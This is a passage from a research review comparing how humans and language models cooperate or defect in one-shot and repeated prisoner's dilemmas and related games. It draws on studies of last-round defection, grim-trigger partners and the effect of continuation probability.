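Defecting in the last round takes some competence, and Teo reads the literature as showing that bigger and more capable models move towards the game-theoretic solution. Several results are consistent with this. GPT-5, the newest of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested, was the only one to defect. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* found that reasoning models played closer to equilibrium than chat models in its finite games with gossip. Teo also cites two 2025 studies in which models tuned for reasoning contributed less to public goods.

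Put in order of release, the models tell a messier story.

| Model | Released | Known last round | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Cooperates | Pal and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | September 2024 | Gives its usual amount | Teo |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Cooperates | Pal and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | No visible change | Affonso |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Cooperates | Pal and colleagues |
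| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Defects | Affonso |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Cooperates | Pal and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Defects | Pal and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Cooperates half as often as in round 9 | Affonso |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Defects | Affonso |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Cooperates slightly less | Affonso |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | No change from round 9 | Affonso |
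| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Defects | Affonso |

The two OpenAI models released since April 2025 and the two Gemini 3 models defect in the last round, and no model released before April 2025 does. This looks like a capability threshold, but Claude is an exception. If capability decided whether models defect, Anthropic's models should have moved towards last-round defection too. Instead, last-round cooperation fell by 29 points for Sonnet 4.5, by 8 for Opus 4.5, and not at all for the two Claude models released in February 2026. Teo describes Affonso's frontier models as collapsing to defection in the last round, which is true of Google's models and GPT-4.1 but not of Anthropic's.

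Whether a model reasons before answering doesn't explain the pattern either. GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning stage and defected in 67 of 68 final rounds. DeepSeek R1 does have one, and Affonso describes its cooperation as flat throughout. He also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised both models' scores in games that require thinking several steps ahead but barely changed their overall cooperation, which fell from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent for Haiku and from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent for Gemini.

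Affonso found no systematic difference in strategic ability between developers' models, including Claude. All 25 models scored between 0.54 and 0.90 on a set of games that includes two versions of a turn-taking game solved by backward induction. I would not rely on the exact scores. In one of the games, two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars and both are paid if the requests total 20 or less, but the lowest possible total is 22. Affonso gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but under those rules a player who asks for 14 against 15 wins everything. Still, a model as capable as Opus 4.6 can very likely work out that defecting earns more when only one round remains.

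I think that a model needs a minimum level of ability to respond to a known last round, and that GPT-4.1 shows this minimum is now quite low. Above that level, the developer's training seems to matter more than further ability. Affonso thinks so too and points to Anthropic's method of training models to follow a written set of principles, though he notes that his data can't establish the cause.

A better test would use models from one developer, some smaller and some larger than the size at which the ending starts to affect play, and would hide the ending in half of the games. Teo's design comes closest, but all of his models are below that size. The newest models in any of these studies date from early 2026, and no tests of models released since mid-2026 seem to have been published.

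## How people and agents play single and very short encounters

A one-shot game gives a player the same incentive to defect as the last round of a repeated game, but the player has no history with the partner to repay, resent or be consistent with. Any reason to cooperate must be one the player brings to the encounter, such as a value, a habit or a guess about how strangers behave.

Playing earlier rounds together can lower cooperation as well as raise it, because many partners have already defected by the last round. Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37 per cent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In a known last round, about 22 per cent of beginners and 3 to 10 per cent of experienced players cooperate.

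A one-shot game looks just like the start of a long one to a trained agent, so the agent can know there will be no second round only if it is told the game's length.

### How often people cooperate with strangers

Affonso takes the 37 per cent from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-analysis of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel separates two reasons to defect. Risk is what a cooperator stands to lose if the partner defects, and temptation is what a defector stands to gain if the partner cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, risk is 1 point and temptation is 2. She found that risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained differences between finitely repeated games. That would mean people defect on strangers largely because they fear the stranger will defect.

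Experiments that vary the payoffs directly have not supported this. Gächter, Lee and colleagues, in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that temptation lowered cooperation in one-shot games and that risk had no significant effect. A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once, so the experiments are probably better evidence. A later version, *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), covers three experiments with 1,993 people, including one that varied the payoff features independently for the same participants.

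Affonso uses the 37 per cent as a human baseline for his language models, whose cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But his models played only ten-round games, against partners who could retaliate, so they had a reason to cooperate that people in one-shot games lacked.

### Practice in repeated games and generosity afterwards

If repeated play creates a habit of cooperating, people who have just played many rounds with the same partner should be more generous to strangers. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested this in *Habits of Virtue* by randomly assigning 96 people at a Harvard laboratory to one of two environments. In one, each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points while mutual cooperation earned 4. In the other, the chance of continuing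 was 1/8 and exploitation earned 6. Mutual defection earned 1 point in both.

Against a grim-trigger partner, a defector in the first environment gains 1 point and loses an expected 21 later. In the second, the defector gains 2 and loses about 0.4. Participants played a similar number of rounds in both, 53 over 10 games in the first and 51 over 45 games in the second.

Everybody then played four one-shot games. People from the cooperative environment were substantially more generous, even in the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give to another. The recipient makes no choices, so expectations about how the recipient will act can't affect the gift. Greater wealth doesn't explain the generosity either, because the other group, which Peysakhovich and Rand gave a larger starting sum, finished the repeated games with slightly more money.

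In a second experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had been selfish to a third person. Across both experiments, people from the other environment said they trusted others less. The environment had much less influence on people who did well on a test of whether they check an intuitive but wrong answer, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts, since deliberation should override a habit.

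This is the best evidence that practice with regular partners changes how people treat strangers, and about fifty rounds were enough. But both groups were trained, so the comparison can't show whether one became kinder or the other meaner. The later games were also not prisoner's dilemmas. And because the repeated games ended at random, nobody had practised playing a round they knew was the last. People who practise with known endings learn to defect in the last round, and they might then be less generous to strangers.

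No independent group seems to have repeated Peysakhovich and Rand's whole design, so the size and reliability of the effect remain uncertain. Peysakhovich and Rand did repeat the dictator-game result online with recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games, which rules out gratitude towards former partners as an explanation. The finding about deliberation appeared in both laboratory experiments.

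### A partner known to play grim trigger

When two people play each other, low cooperation may reflect selfishness or doubts about the partner. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the doubt by having people play a computer program and telling them it used grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules, and the screen showed them the program's move for each round before they chose.

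Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. Players earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, 120 for exploiting the program and 15 for being exploited. Cooperation earns more than defection when the continuation probability is above 1/2, the same threshold as with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player should therefore cooperate throughout the eight games with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.7, and defect throughout the other sixteen.

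The participants were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers. Duffy and colleagues compared the participants' first-round cooperation with rates they calculated from published estimates for games between people.

| Continuation probability | Students against the program | Online workers against the program | People against people, beginners (estimated) | People against people, after 25 games (estimated) |
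|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 25.5% | 45.5% | 16.1% |
| 0.7 | 76.25% | 73.83% | 56% | 62.7% |

The students responded much more strongly to the chance of another round than people do when they play other people. This suggests that uncertainty about the partner usually hides much of people's sensitivity to future rounds.

A quarter of the online workers cooperated when the continuation probability was 0.1, even though such a game lasts 1.1 rounds on average and is close to one-shot. Their partner was a program whose strategy they knew, so kindness and optimism about the partner are unlikely explanations. Duffy and colleagues propose something close to a cooperative habit, in which people who don't fully understand the problem fall back on whatever usually works outside the laboratory. In support of this, more patient people cooperated more in the first round, but only among those with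 lower scores on the reflection test.

Inexperience accounts for a good deal of the gap between the students' 9.5 per cent and the 37 per cent in the meta-analysis, so concern for other people can't explain all of it. In the table's estimates, first-round cooperation between people at 0.1 falls from 45.5 per cent to 16.1 per cent over 25 games.

Only two of the students and one of the online workers made the best choice in every round, and over half of each group made the mistake of cooperating in the first round when the continuation probability was 0.4. A player who does this and then defects loses only 9 points on average, but the size of the loss explains only part of the pattern. Students cooperated in the first round 9.5 per cent of the time at a probability of 0.1, which loses 36 points, and defected in the first round 24 per cent of the time at 0.7, which loses 60 points.

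About half of the participants also cooperated at least once after they had defected, even though the program was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. Others cooperated at first, then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common with experience. It makes no sense under their rules, because the chance of stopping is the same after every round. Researchers often use random endings to prevent endgame effects, but some people evidently still defect when they guess that the game is about to end.

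### Language models in single encounters

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four one-shot games: a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0; a three-player public goods game; a trust game; and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

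Five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues summarise the outcomes as average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everybody defects and 1 is what they earn if everybody cooperates. The average across the four one-shot games was 0.072. In the prisoner's dilemma, this scaled average equals the share of cooperative moves. If five models always defected and GPT-4o cooperated half the time, that share would be 1/12, or 0.083, so GPT-4o alone could account for nearly all the cooperation.

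Gemini 3 Flash defected whether it answered at once or reasoned first. This is evidence against the idea that language models have absorbed a cooperative habit from human writing, because such a habit should make a model cooperate more when it answers at once. The researchers suggest that the model may defect without reasoning because developers now train even non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models.

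The prompts also told every model to maximise its own points, which weakens the inference. Pal and colleagues found that a similar sentence was enough to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from ever opening with cooperation, so a model may defect on strangers because the prompt told it to look after itself. Affonso's prompts gave no such goal, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-total defection here and its 32 per cent cooperation in Affonso's final rounds is not evidence that it felt an obligation to partners it knew.

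Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the repeated condition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. In two reputation conditions, players met a new partner every round and saw either the partner's past moves or a fuller record that included the moves of the partner's earlier partners. Players could also let a mediator whose rules they knew choose their move, or sign a contract that attached payments to particular moves.

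| Condition | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own moves | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. In the one-shot games, GPT-4o and what little cooperation there was disappear. In the repeated games, the models that remain cooperate almost all the time. The same six models therefore went from almost always defecting to cooperating a good deal once a partner could respond, with no change to their training, as we would expect under the view based on later rewards.

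In the reputation conditions, players meet each partner only once but carry their record with them, which places these conditions between a single encounter and a long relationship. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, the opposite of reciprocity. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although this should have weakened their incentive to cooperate.

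### Changing the chance of another round

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found that continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 made no noticeable difference. The models may still have taken the probability into account. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both grim trigger and tit-for-tat deter defection at any probability of at least 1/2, so the best reply to such partners is the same at all three values.

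Pal and colleagues tested a wider range of ending probabilities. They told five models that the interaction had a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 of ending after each round, and asked what each model would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the previous round.

| Model | Change as the stopping probability rose |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None; it defected only after its partner had exploited it |
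| Llama 3.3 70B | None; it played grim trigger throughout |
| GPT-4o | Its cooperation after mutual defection varied, but in no steady direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | It cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation |
| GPT-5 | It cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection |

Gemini and GPT-5 adapted to the stopping probability in the direction that theory predicts, but neither produced an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values. Llama ignored the stopping probability and played grim trigger at all four, which is an equilibrium strategy with these payoffs up to a stopping probability of exactly 0.5. Whether a model responds to the horizon therefore doesn't reliably show whether it plays well.

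Partners could exploit Claude's fixed rule. It defected for one round after being exploited, then cooperated again even if both players had just defected. A partner who always defects therefore earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. If p is the continuation probability, that partner's expected total is (5 + p)/(1 − p²), against 3/(1 − p) for a partner who always cooperates. At a stopping probability of 0.01, constant defection earns 301 points and cooperation 300. At 0.5, constant defection earns 7.33 and cooperation 6. Claude's forgiveness is therefore a serious weakness only in short games, and a model that adjusted to the horizon would have become stricter as games got shorter.

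Opening with cooperation was therefore not clearly wrong at any of the four values. The informative values lie between 0.5 and 1, where 1 is the one-shot game.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models met ten kinds of programmed player, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. They used stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.75. The highest favours defection even against grim trigger. Each tournament began with 24 players and had five phases. After each phase, strategies multiplied according to the square of their score relative to the average. A strategy with two copies would vanish after one phase if it scored less than half the average.

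Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and later Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, kept cooperating, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as catastrophic in hostile environments. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated the OpenAI model and all but one of its other rivals. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in a tournament with a stopping probability of 0.1, was more forgiving than the Google and OpenAI models but still did better than OpenAI's model when the two played each other.

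These tournaments are weaker evidence about the horizon's effect than Pal and colleagues' prompts. The population changes from phase to phase, so a model may cooperate less at a stopping probability of 0.75 because it meets more defectors. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each combination of models and stopping probability only once. All five models are small by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 defected in nearly all of Tewolde and colleagues' single encounters, so the company's models no longer share the trusting style of 2023 and 2024.

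### From repeated training to a single encounter

The models in these experiments did not learn to cooperate by playing repeated dilemmas for reward. Agents that did learn this way, such as Friedrich's sellers and the models Piche and colleagues trained, later played the kind of games they had trained on. Their researchers describe no test against a stranger in a single announced round.

The closest experiment on transfer went in the opposite direction, from short games to a longer one. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, groups of four language models played two three-round prisoner's dilemmas and a three-round public goods game, then a ten-round public goods game in which they could punish one another. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the records, and the researchers added it to the next prompt. Groups that played every stage earned 153.6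 tokens in the final game, 27.4 per cent less than the 211.7 earned by groups that played it without the earlier stages.

The strategic lessons lowered the groups' earnings. When the researchers replaced them with empty advice, such as telling the agents to consider their options carefully, groups that had played the same sequence earned 251.1 tokens. Pessimism carried over from the early games appeared in 62 per cent of the reasoning traces with the strategic lessons and in under 5 per cent without them, so the pessimistic traces described earlier were typical of the condition with lessons. But the paper reports a cooperation rate of 0.0 per cent for both versions, so the higher earnings don't show that the agents cooperated more by its measure.

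This shows that language models can apply a strategic lesson in a game where it no longer holds. But the lesson was in the prompt, not a habit stored in the weights, so the evidence for the view that trained agents act from habit still comes from simulations of evolution and human experiments such as Peysakhovich and Rand's.

Single encounters would test that view only if the researchers looked beyond the first one. An agent trained on ten-round games has estimates of 32 for cooperating at the start and 14 for defecting, so it will cooperate by mistake with its first one-shot stranger. The important question is how long it keeps cooperating as it learns from single encounters. Suppose every stranger cooperates, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to the reward. The estimate for cooperating falls below 14 after ten cooperative moves, and below 5, the true value of defecting,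 after 26, so without random exploration the agent cooperates at most 26 more times. Cooperation that lasted much longer would need another explanation.

Language models suit a simpler version of the test because newer ones, when told to maximise their points, almost never cooperate in one-shot games before training. A researcher could have a model play a hundred single encounters, telling it that each is a one-off, then train it with reciprocating partners in long games and repeat the hundred encounters. If it cooperated in 2 encounters before training and 20 after, the rise of 18 percentage points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 26. To separate the effect of lasting partners from the effect of any training on dilemmas, the researcher would also need to train a second copy for as many rounds in very short games, like those Peysakhovich and Rand's comparison group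 played.
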